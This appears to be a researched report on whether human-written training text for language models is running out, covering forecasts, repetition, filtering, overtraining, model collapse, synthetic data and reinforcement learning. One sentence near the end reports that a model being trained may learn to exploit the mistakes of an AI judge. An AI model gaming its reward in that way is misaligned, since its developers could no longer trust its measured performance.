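| GLM 4.5, Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 8% |

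Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen3 a year later, the largest of these datasets grew by a factor of 2.4, the annual rate in the 2024 forecast. The match is partly luck, and one year is a short test. Over the next four months, no developer in the table passed Alibaba, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about as much text as Meta had used a year earlier.

The table leaves out Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI lists 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, and it would be odd to train one of the two models on more than six times as much text as the other. Epoch AI does not mark which dataset sizes are estimates, but the larger figure looks like it was calculated from the model's estimated compute. If the figure were correct, OpenAI alone would already have used half the effective stock.

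Comparing the other figures with 300 trillion makes the limit look further away than it may be. The 300 trillion includes the benefit of repetition, while Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's numbers, describes them as counts of unique data points. The 2024 estimate implies 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text, and Qwen3's 36 trillion is 24 to 60 per cent of that. A developer that started from Qwen3's total and increased its data 2.4-fold a year would run out of new good text between late 2025 and the end of 2026, and would then have to repeat text.

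The counts have other faults. Our World in Data gives the unit for language as tokens in one place and words in another, and the two differ by about a fifth. Meta trained Llama 4 on images as well as text, so its count isn't for text alone. The totals also don't separate human-written text from any generated by other models.

The biggest gap concerns the companies that train the most powerful models. OpenAI did not disclose how much text it used to train GPT-4, so Epoch AI's figure of 4.9 trillion is an estimate. Google did not disclose the amount for Gemini Ultra either. Epoch AI's list has no dataset size for any Claude or Gemini model, for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, or for Grok 3 or Grok 4. Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train some of these models from the number of processors and the length of training. But those estimates alone can't show how much human text was used, because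 the same computation could have gone into a larger model, more text, or many attempts at the same problems during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers.

### How the forecasts stand in October 2026

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was right about demand but underestimated supply, and good text had not run out by the end of 2025. Villalobos and colleagues expected datasets to reach about 9 trillion words in 2024. In April of that year, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. A year later, Qwen3's training data came to roughly 29 trillion words, well above the top of their estimated range for the whole stock of high-quality text.

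The failure deserves some leniency because the 2022 paper listed among its limitations that someone might find better ways to extract high-quality text from low-quality sources, which is largely what happened. But this was also the most important input, and the paper's 90 per cent interval of barely two years covered only the uncertainty within its forecasting method, not the possibility that the method was wrong. The separate forecasts for low-quality text and images have medians of 2032 or later and are not yet due.

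The period covered by the 2024 forecast has only just begun. An open developer starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have had to increase its data more than eightfold in 17 months to reach 300 trillion by October 2026. That is about 4.5-fold a year, faster than either of Epoch AI's growth rates, so it is unlikely that any has done so. A closed laboratory could have, without outsiders knowing. The forecast will have failed if the largest datasets are still far below the stock after 2032, but this may become impossible to check if the leading laboratories keep withholding their figures.

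The claim that a shortage of text would halt scaling has held up worst so far. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI also found little public evidence in 2025 that scaling laws were breaking down. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, among the first models known to have been trained with more compute than GPT-4, had improved on tests about as much as expected from the trend.

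People who think scaling did stall can point to OpenAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that OpenAI then broke its pattern of making each new GPT model roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. This is real evidence that one company paused one kind of scaling, but it is poor evidence that text had run out. By the 20-token rule, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens. That is just under the lowest figure for distinct, usable text implied by Epoch AI's estimate, and less than a fifth of the stock once repetition is counted. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI was disappointed because it had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which is a simpler explanation.

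Epoch AI's forecast of a 20 per cent chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 is still unresolved. Its researchers never defined "significantly", so people could disagree about whether even an obvious slowdown counted. They could also disagree about whether data was the cause.

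## Repeating, filtering and overtraining on the same text

How long a fixed stock of text lasts depends partly on how developers use it. Training on the same text several times makes it last longer. Stricter filtering leaves less text to train on, and training smaller models on more text uses up the stock sooner. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already allows for some filtering and repetition, so a change in either would move the forecast date.

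### What a repeated token is worth

Before 2023, most developers of large language models made a single pass through their training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repeating the text would reduce performance. They trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In one set of tests, they fixed the model's size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how much of the text was distinct. A model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a prediction error only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly for up to about four passes.

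The team summed up its results in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are three repeats, so

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7U

In four passes, the model reads 4U tokens and gets the benefit of 3.7U. For forty passes (39 repeats), the same calculation gives 14.9U, about four times the effective data for ten times the computation. The effective data, D′, cannot exceed 16U, however many passes the model makes.

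If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, training on the same text four times instead of once delays the date when demand exceeds supply by about 18 months. Going from four passes to forty adds only another 19 months.

An extra pass can harm a model, although this formula implies that it never does. A model that reads the same text too many times overfits, meaning it memorises particular passages and gets worse at predicting text it has not seen. Muennighoff and his co-authors saw this in some of their runs, including those with 44 passes, and acknowledged that the formula does not describe it.

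Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeats lose value much faster than the 2023 formula predicts. They compared each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text, to find how much fresh text would have given the same error. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. But the average repeated token had lost half its value after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this would take about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher error than a single pass over the same text, which cannot happen under the formula.

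Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models of only 23 to 361 million parameters, so their numbers may not hold for large ones. Five passes give 4.5U under the 2023 formula and about 3U if repeated text is worth half as much as fresh text. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that difference moves the forecast crossing date by less than six months.

Model size could matter more. Chai and Xiong found that the extra error grows almost in proportion to RN/U, the number of repeats divided by the distinct tokens available for each parameter. If the model grows and the text doesn't, each repeat adds more error. In their tests, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. The best number hardly changes if the text grows along with the model, but a developer that has run out of text has no more to add.

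*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, the useful number of passes rises with the amount of data. This gives some reason for optimism, but linear regression is far simpler than a language model, so the result is only a hint about what happens with trillions of tokens.

### Overfitting and how to delay it

Computation is growing much faster than text, so researchers have begun to ask how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on just 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, repeating the text helped at first and then made the model worse. Making the model larger also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

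They got much further with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps pushing it away from zero, so the effects of a single odd passage fade and recurring patterns remain. Developers usually set weight decay at 0.1, but Kim's team found that 3.2, about 30 times as strong, worked best for their two largest models. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and the best one matched what ordinary training would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

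The team then added ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and with the text in a different order. Averaging their predictions cancels some of the mistakes that each model makes by chance. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's larger figure of 5.17 times is the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models.

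Even the smaller gain takes a lot of computation. Based on the settings that Kim and colleagues describe, the five models together used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 11,000 times as much as one compute-optimal pass over the same 200 million tokens. If a frontier developer had just used all its text in a compute-optimal run, and its compute grew fivefold a year, it would need nearly six years to reach 11,000 times the compute of that run. It could get part of the gain sooner, since three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Running several models for every answer would also take a lot of computation, but the team trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

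They also tried the approach on a model that people use, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion. Part of this gain came from better settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent before any repetition or ensembling.

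Work from 2026 mostly supports these findings, at similarly small scales. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens and found the lowest error after roughly 9 to 14 passes. Error rose with further passes, but ensembles delayed and reduced the rise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained on each passage and on a copy with random tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Their largest dataset held 400 million tokens, which they call small relative to frontier training.

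The effect of repeating text also depends on the model's design. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixtures of experts began to do worse than ordinary models at 16 to 32 passes over the same text, whether it was web pages, academic papers, code or encyclopedia articles.

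Another proposal, pre-pretraining, has held up less well. Before training a model on any language, the developer trains it on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or patterns from a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. The hope is that the model learns to track structure and then needs less text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4 per cent, then found that it disappeared when they chose the model's starting parameters better. With total computation held equal, pre-pretraining never gave a lower error on natural text than training only on language, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When added to ordinary training, it did help models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens, so it is unlikely to help a developer that has trillions.

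None of these experiments comes near frontier scale. Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 20,000 times as much. Kim and colleagues project that the savings will persist with more text, but warn that the fits behind this projection are noisy. The evidence for a few passes over the same text is stronger. Muennighoff and colleagues cite Galactica, a 2022 model with 120 billion parameters, whose error on unseen text kept falling through 4.25 passes. But nobody trained a matching model on fresh text, so it is unknown how much repetition hurt Galactica's performance.

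### How filtered web pages came to beat books and papers

The amount of text available to repeat depends on how much is left after filtering. Until about 2023, developers treated books, papers and encyclopedias as high-quality data and web pages as filler. RefinedWeb, a dataset released that year, changed this view by showing that carefully cleaned web pages alone could train better models than the curated collections. In 2024, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the supply of high-quality text because of this finding.

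The cleaning consists mostly of simple rules. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied each rule separately to a sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of the web. Keeping only pages that a classifier recognised as English left 28 per cent of the text. Dropping pages that repeat their own lines or phrases left 45 per cent, and requiring at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", left 50 per cent. A reproduction of the RefinedWeb recipe, which combines these rules with similar ones, left 13 per cent. Much of the discarded text is therefore in other languages and not necessarily bad.

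Two projects in 2024 went further by using a classifier to judge quality. Developers train the classifier on examples of the writing they want and of ordinary web pages, then use it to score every document by which kind it resembles. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of the larger FineWeb dataset, selected for educational content. DCLM-Baseline, from the DataComp-LM project, keeps roughly the top tenth of the documents that pass the RefinedWeb rules. That comes to 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 2 per cent of the original text.

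These projects also remove duplicates. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document from its word sequences and treats documents with nearly the same fingerprint as copies. Without this step, a model would read a page that has a hundred copies a hundred times in every pass. An earlier experiment, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that repeating just 0.1 per cent of the training data a hundred times made a model significantly worse. Training on the whole dataset four times does far less damage than repeating a small part of it many times.

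Removing every copy can throw away useful information, though, because people apparently copy good pages more often than bad ones. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on 22 tasks for models with 7 billion parameters trained on different samples of DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on a sample that kept whole groups of copies scored 34.1, and the one trained on a sample drawn after copies were removed scored 41.7. When the team kept a single copy of only those documents that had at least seven copies, discarding over 96 per cent of the documents, the score rose to 45.8.

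### Strict filters or more text

Strict filtering raises the average quality of the tokens but leaves fewer of them, so a developer has to choose between training many times on a small, excellent dataset and training once on a large, mediocre one.

Fang and colleagues tested this with a model of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over strictly filtered DCLM text beat one pass over a RefinedWeb-style dataset ten times larger, but only after the team doubled the weight decay. Repetition still lowered the model's average score, which was 0.550 after one pass over fresh DCLM text and 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where 3.6 passes over strictly chosen text did better than a single pass over more varied text.

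Mohri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they gave their models far more computation relative to the amount of text. They compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions. With little computation, the raw text was the worst choice. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with the raw text than with any filtered version. They even benefited from extra documents with the words shuffled into random order, perhaps because these documents still contain related words together, such as "Paris" and "France".

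These results are compatible if the best filter depends on how much compute a developer has for each token of text. A developer should train on the best text first and add the rest only if it has enough compute to exhaust the best. Fang and colleagues expected their result to reverse once data became much scarcer than compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* likewise suggests that moderate filtering with some repetition is probably better than either extreme.

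It is much less clear when a frontier developer should loosen its filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of documents to keep rose from 3 per cent in runs below 10²¹ FLOP to 30 per cent beyond 10²³. If that trend continued, keeping every document would be best at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which frontier runs have already passed. But the experiment started from a dataset that others had already cleaned. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in similar tests and suggests that the other result may depend on extrapolation. Mohri's team estimates that training on all 240 trillion tokens in its copy of Common Crawl would become better than training on the RefinedWeb selection at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest run that Epoch AI lists, and would take nearly five years to reach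 at the recent rate of growth.

### Why developers use more text than they need

Developers train a model once, but a popular model then runs for months or years. They overtrain because a model with half the parameters costs about half as much to run.

Meta made this trade with Llama 3 70B, training its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 20-token rule, the best model for that much compute would have had about 230 billion parameters and needed only 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than three times as much text and got a model that needs less than a third as much compute to run, but performs somewhat worse than the larger model would have.

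The ratio varies widely among models whose developers publish both numbers.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72 billion | 18 | 250 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion, 22 billion in use per token | 36 | 150, or 1,600 for those in use |

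Qwen3 has two ratios because it is a mixture of experts, and the compute needed to run it depends mainly on the parameters in use. Meta overtrained its small models heavily and its largest only about twofold. Outsiders cannot tell how much the leading closed labs overtrain their biggest models.

The effect on the forecast follows from the equations for training compute. If a developer uses k times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, then D = 20kN. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

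D = √(20kC/6)

The need for text rises with the square root of k. Overtraining by a factor of 5 requires 2.2 times as much text, and overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, this brings the crossing forward by about 11 months and 2.6 years, respectively. Epoch AI published almost exactly these shifts in 2024, projecting full use of the stock in 2028 with compute-optimal training, 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. In its simplified model of costs and revenues, overtraining by as much as 100 times might be profitable, depending on how much demand rises as models improve.

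There is no public sign that the 2025 case came true. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that computation went to pretraining, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens for compute-optimal training and about 410 trillion for hundredfold overtraining. The open models closest to hundredfold overtraining, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3, were trained with about a hundredth of that computation or less.

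When text is scarce, the best model size may also change. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended a smaller model and more passes over the data. With 25 billion distinct tokens, their recommended model beat the one sized by the Chinchilla rule, despite having 27 per cent fewer parameters. Chai and Xiong instead found a slight advantage for larger models. If the 2023 result is more reliable, scarcity gives developers another reason to overtrain.

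### What the practices do together

Overtraining uses text faster, but it also makes repetition more effective. Chai and Xiong found that repeated text is worth half as much as fresh text at about five passes when a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes when it is trained on 300. The same distinct text is then about 1.8 times as useful. But the developer needs 3.9 times as much text for a given amount of computation, so repetition offsets less than half of the extra demand.

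The next table combines all the choices for Common Crawl. It assumes four passes over everything the filter keeps and shows the largest training run, in FLOP, that the text could support.

| Filter | Distinct text (trillions of tokens) | Compute-optimal | Overtrained tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| RefinedWeb rules | 31 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| None | 240 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

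Common Crawl, filtered with the RefinedWeb rules, would barely cover the largest run that Epoch AI lists if that run were overtrained as much as Llama 3 70B. With the strictest filter, it would have fallen short some time ago, even without overtraining. Developers also have text from other sources, and they can loosen the filter or add text that models have rewritten.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, training on the same text four times instead of once delays the limit by about 21 months, while tenfold overtraining brings it forward by about 17 months. Using no filter instead of the strictest one delays it by five years. The choice of filter therefore affects the date most, but the direct evidence for dropping the filter comes from samples of no more than 10 billion tokens.

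## Synthetic data and the prediction that models would degrade on it

If synthetic data could replace human text, the size of the web would matter much less, because models write far faster than people do. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more than all of Qwen3's training data. But in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had proved useful for training only in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, and other researchers predicted that models trained on the output of earlier models would get steadily worse.

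### Training on copies of copies

This predicted decline is called model collapse. The best-known evidence for it comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset instead of the real articles, and repeated the process for nine generations.

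Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model's perplexity on real text was 34, down from 115 before it had seen any of the articles. Models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than the first one, but still well below 115, so they had learned part of the task from generated text alone. The damage was minor when every generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original data.

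Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample misses some of them. If something makes up a fraction q of the text and the model generates M samples, the chance that it never appears is

(1 − q)ᴹ ≈ e^(−qM)

Something that should appear once on average (q = 1/M) is therefore missing 37 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, the next model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, so it gives the missing item a probability of zero and no later model can produce it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain of such models eventually produces only one item. Their language models never reached that point, but by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

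The team probably made the degradation worse by using beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it leaves out unusual wording that the model could have produced.

### Keeping the original text

Shumailov and colleagues warned against indiscriminate use of generated text and asked developers to preserve their access to human data. Some press coverage dropped that qualification. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a *Scientific American* article that says AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* was more careful and explained that the models would drift rather than stop working.

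The *Nature* experiment discarded most or all of the original data at each step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories and had each model write an equally large set. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The table shows the prediction error of a model with 9 million parameters.

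| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| Original stories only (first model) | 1.82 |
| Original stories plus three generated sets (fourth model) | 1.74 |
| Latest generated set only (fourth model) | 2.39 |
| Generated stories only, but as many as in the second row (fourth model) | 2.18 |

With replacement, the error reached 2.91 by the tenth model. When the team made the models favour likely words more strongly, the error reached 5.82 by the fourth model. This supports the suspicion about beam search. Larger models of up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern.

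The team also worked out why keeping the old data helps, using linear regression. Let v be the error of a model fitted to real data alone. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds fresh noise, and the error after n rounds is nv. If the data accumulate, the newest set in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds v/i² to the squared error:

error = v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.645v

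After ten rounds the error is 10v with replacement and about 1.55v with accumulation. It can never exceed 1.645v, however many rounds follow.

The language experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether synthetic text can replace human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so no human text was involved. The models in the accumulating version were also trained on four times as much text as the first model, which could explain their lower error. Another of the team's tests suggests that the generated stories added little, because the models that wrote them had learned only from the originals. Training once on a fifth of the original stories gave an error of 2.56. Adding three generated sets lowered it to 2.28, but training three times on the same original stories lowered it to 1.99.

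### Which assumption fits practice

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions of it. They argue that accumulating data is much closer to what developers do than replacing it, since the internet's existing text remains available after a model is trained and the leading laboratories already hold large archives of human text. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiment, so he is not a neutral judge, but the argument is convincing because a developer whose new data turns out badly can go back to the old data.

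*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that mixing synthetic data with real data generally causes a lasting loss of performance unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Its disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is partly one of definition, because they count error as collapse only if it grows without limit. In their regression example, many rounds of training on accumulated data can leave the error as much as 64 per cent higher than that of a model fitted to real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also criticises accumulation for this added error. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data falls towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

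Synthetic text on the web is harder to control, because developers do not choose what other people publish. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. It also criticises earlier theory for considering a single chain of models, when thousands of models add text to a shared pool. Text collected before about 2023 avoids this problem, but new human text becomes harder to find. That makes little difference to Epoch AI's forecast of when text would run out, because the date hardly depended on growth in the stock of text.

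The strong prediction, that any synthetic text eventually ruins a model, has failed. Developers have deliberately trained capable models on trillions of tokens of synthetic text. The narrower concern, that models will get worse at rare cases, is still unresolved. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some uncommon material and minority groups to bear much of the harm, but they do not know how much will be lost or how quickly. The usual measurements are not enough to resolve this because they track average error, which can stay low despite such losses.

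### How developers make useful synthetic text

Useful synthetic text draws on information that the model being trained does not already have. That information might come from a document that the generator rewrites, or from a stronger model.

Microsoft's Phi models popularised the textbook approach from 2023, training on textbook-style lessons and exercises written by larger models. Microsoft says synthetic data made up about 40 per cent of the training tokens for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped write that data, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi-4's developers also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

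Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare textbook-style text with rewritten web pages. The textbook-style text, which a 7-billion-parameter model generated from keywords, was notably worse than ordinary web pages when used alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than the originals. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds originals reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained only on originals. The best synthetic share settled at around 30 per cent. A generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one.

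A frontier developer would probably see smaller gains. The original pages came from unfiltered Common Crawl, so some of the improvement may have come from cleaning up text that a good filter would have removed. Synthetic text also seemed to help less as the models grew.

Rewriting web pages with a language model takes little compute compared with the largest training runs, which helps explain how quickly the practice spread. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model could write 8 trillion tokens with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting the compute needed to read the source pages. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used nearly 4,000 times as much. In the test described in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents averaging 1,243 tokens as Wikipedia-style articles averaging 708, and the researchers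 mixed these with the originals.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied the idea to Common Crawl and produced 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were synthetic. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from this dataset. The model scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a broad set of exam questions, but only 0.5 points higher on average across ten tests. Some of that gain came from better filtering.

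Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) compares rewriting with repetition more directly. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritings answered 28.9 per cent. Rewriting adds no new facts, but seeing each fact in different words seems to help the model learn it rather than memorize the wording.

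By 2026 synthetic text could make up a large part of a training set. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text and 0.8 trillion were code. If all the synthetic tokens went into the 20-trillion-token mix prepared for the largest model, they made up about 40 per cent of it.

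Some researchers have stopped training on human text entirely. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three models of 600 million parameters, one trained on synthetic text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. The synthetic model scored 11 to 17 points higher than the other two, even after they got extra training in answering questions. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the other two models did no better than chance on a standard exam, so the comparison is weak evidence about large models.

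Synthetic data that isn't language has done much worse. Besides the failures described earlier, Stern and colleagues found that mixing artificial sequences in throughout training, instead of putting them first, still did not significantly improve results on natural text.

### Learning from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's work, so a developer can generate many solutions and keep only the correct ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, collected about 600,000 reasoning samples this way for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained smaller models on these and 200,000 samples of other kinds, a practice called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the same starting model solved 47.0 per cent after learning by trial and error. Distillation spreads an ability efficiently,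 but somebody has to train the stronger model first, so it can't replace human text at the frontier.

Trial and error is the basis of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's method then compares each attempt with the others:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

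Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. People supply the problem and a way of checking the answer, and the model writes everything else. An early version of R1 went from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the same competition through reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning therefore uses computation to improve performance, with very little new human text.

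The method can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then equal. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it in a batch of 16. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that, given enough attempts, models could solve as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it, or more. On that evidence, the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Nvidia researchers disputed this in *ProRL* (2025), where longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved.

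A program can't check essays, legal advice or long-range plans against a known answer. Developers can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and DeepSeek avoided such judges in its early version for that reason. A model also can't discover by trial and error what happened in a small town in 1911. It still needs text or some other record for facts like that.

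### Was the text limit avoided or felt?

Developers shifted much of their effort towards synthetic text and reinforcement learning after 2024, and people disagree about why. Some think the predicted shortage of human text never mattered because better methods arrived first. Others think developers changed their methods because adding more human text no longer improved models enough. If the second view is right, the forecasters correctly predicted that limited human text would constrain developers, and were wrong only that this would stop scaling.

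Some developers say they use synthetic data because web text is scarce. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which describes an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, presents rewriting as a response to "the scaling limits of crawlable web data". In *Nemotron-CC*, Nvidia complained that strict filters discard 90 per cent of the web and leave too little for a 15-trillion-token training run.

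Synthetic text has helped even where human text was plentiful. Kang and colleagues had far more web text than their small models could use, but the models still learned faster from a mixture of web and synthetic text. Microsoft began training its Phi models partly on synthetic text in 2023, when the largest datasets were a small fraction of the web. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores so much that developers would have wanted it even with unlimited text.

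A shortage of good text probably encouraged laboratories to train on rewritten text, while reinforcement learning would probably have spread anyway. The leading laboratories hold the training records from 2024 that could settle the question. If those records showed many passes over the best human text and steadily looser filters, the laboratories were already running short of good text. A single pass over strictly filtered text would suggest that they were not.

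A developer could also test whether a shortage of human text matters by training two large models with equal computation, giving one extra, previously unused human text and the other the same amount of synthetic text. If the model given human text performed clearly better, the shortage was limiting performance even though scaling continued. If the other model did as well or better, more human text from the web would have made little difference. Kang and colleagues' comparison stopped at 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and they say their findings need checking on models above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

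## Video, licensed archives and private data as further supplies

Images, video and private messages could add to the supply of public text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published central estimates, in tokens or the equivalent, of 300 trillion for images, 1,350 trillion for video and 3,100 trillion for all online text, including private text. The indexed web, by comparison, holds 510 trillion. But the estimates for images and video depend heavily on how one converts them into tokens, and developers cannot lawfully collect much of the private text.

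### How many tokens a picture is worth

There is no obvious way to say how much text an image equals, so Villalobos and colleagues took a value between two extremes. An earlier study had found that an image holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text. The software that encodes images for a model often uses several hundred tokens. The geometric mean of 3 and 300 is 30. People take roughly a trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to

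10 trillion images × 30 tokens = 300 trillion tokens

This counts every photograph taken, including the many that never leave the owner's phone.

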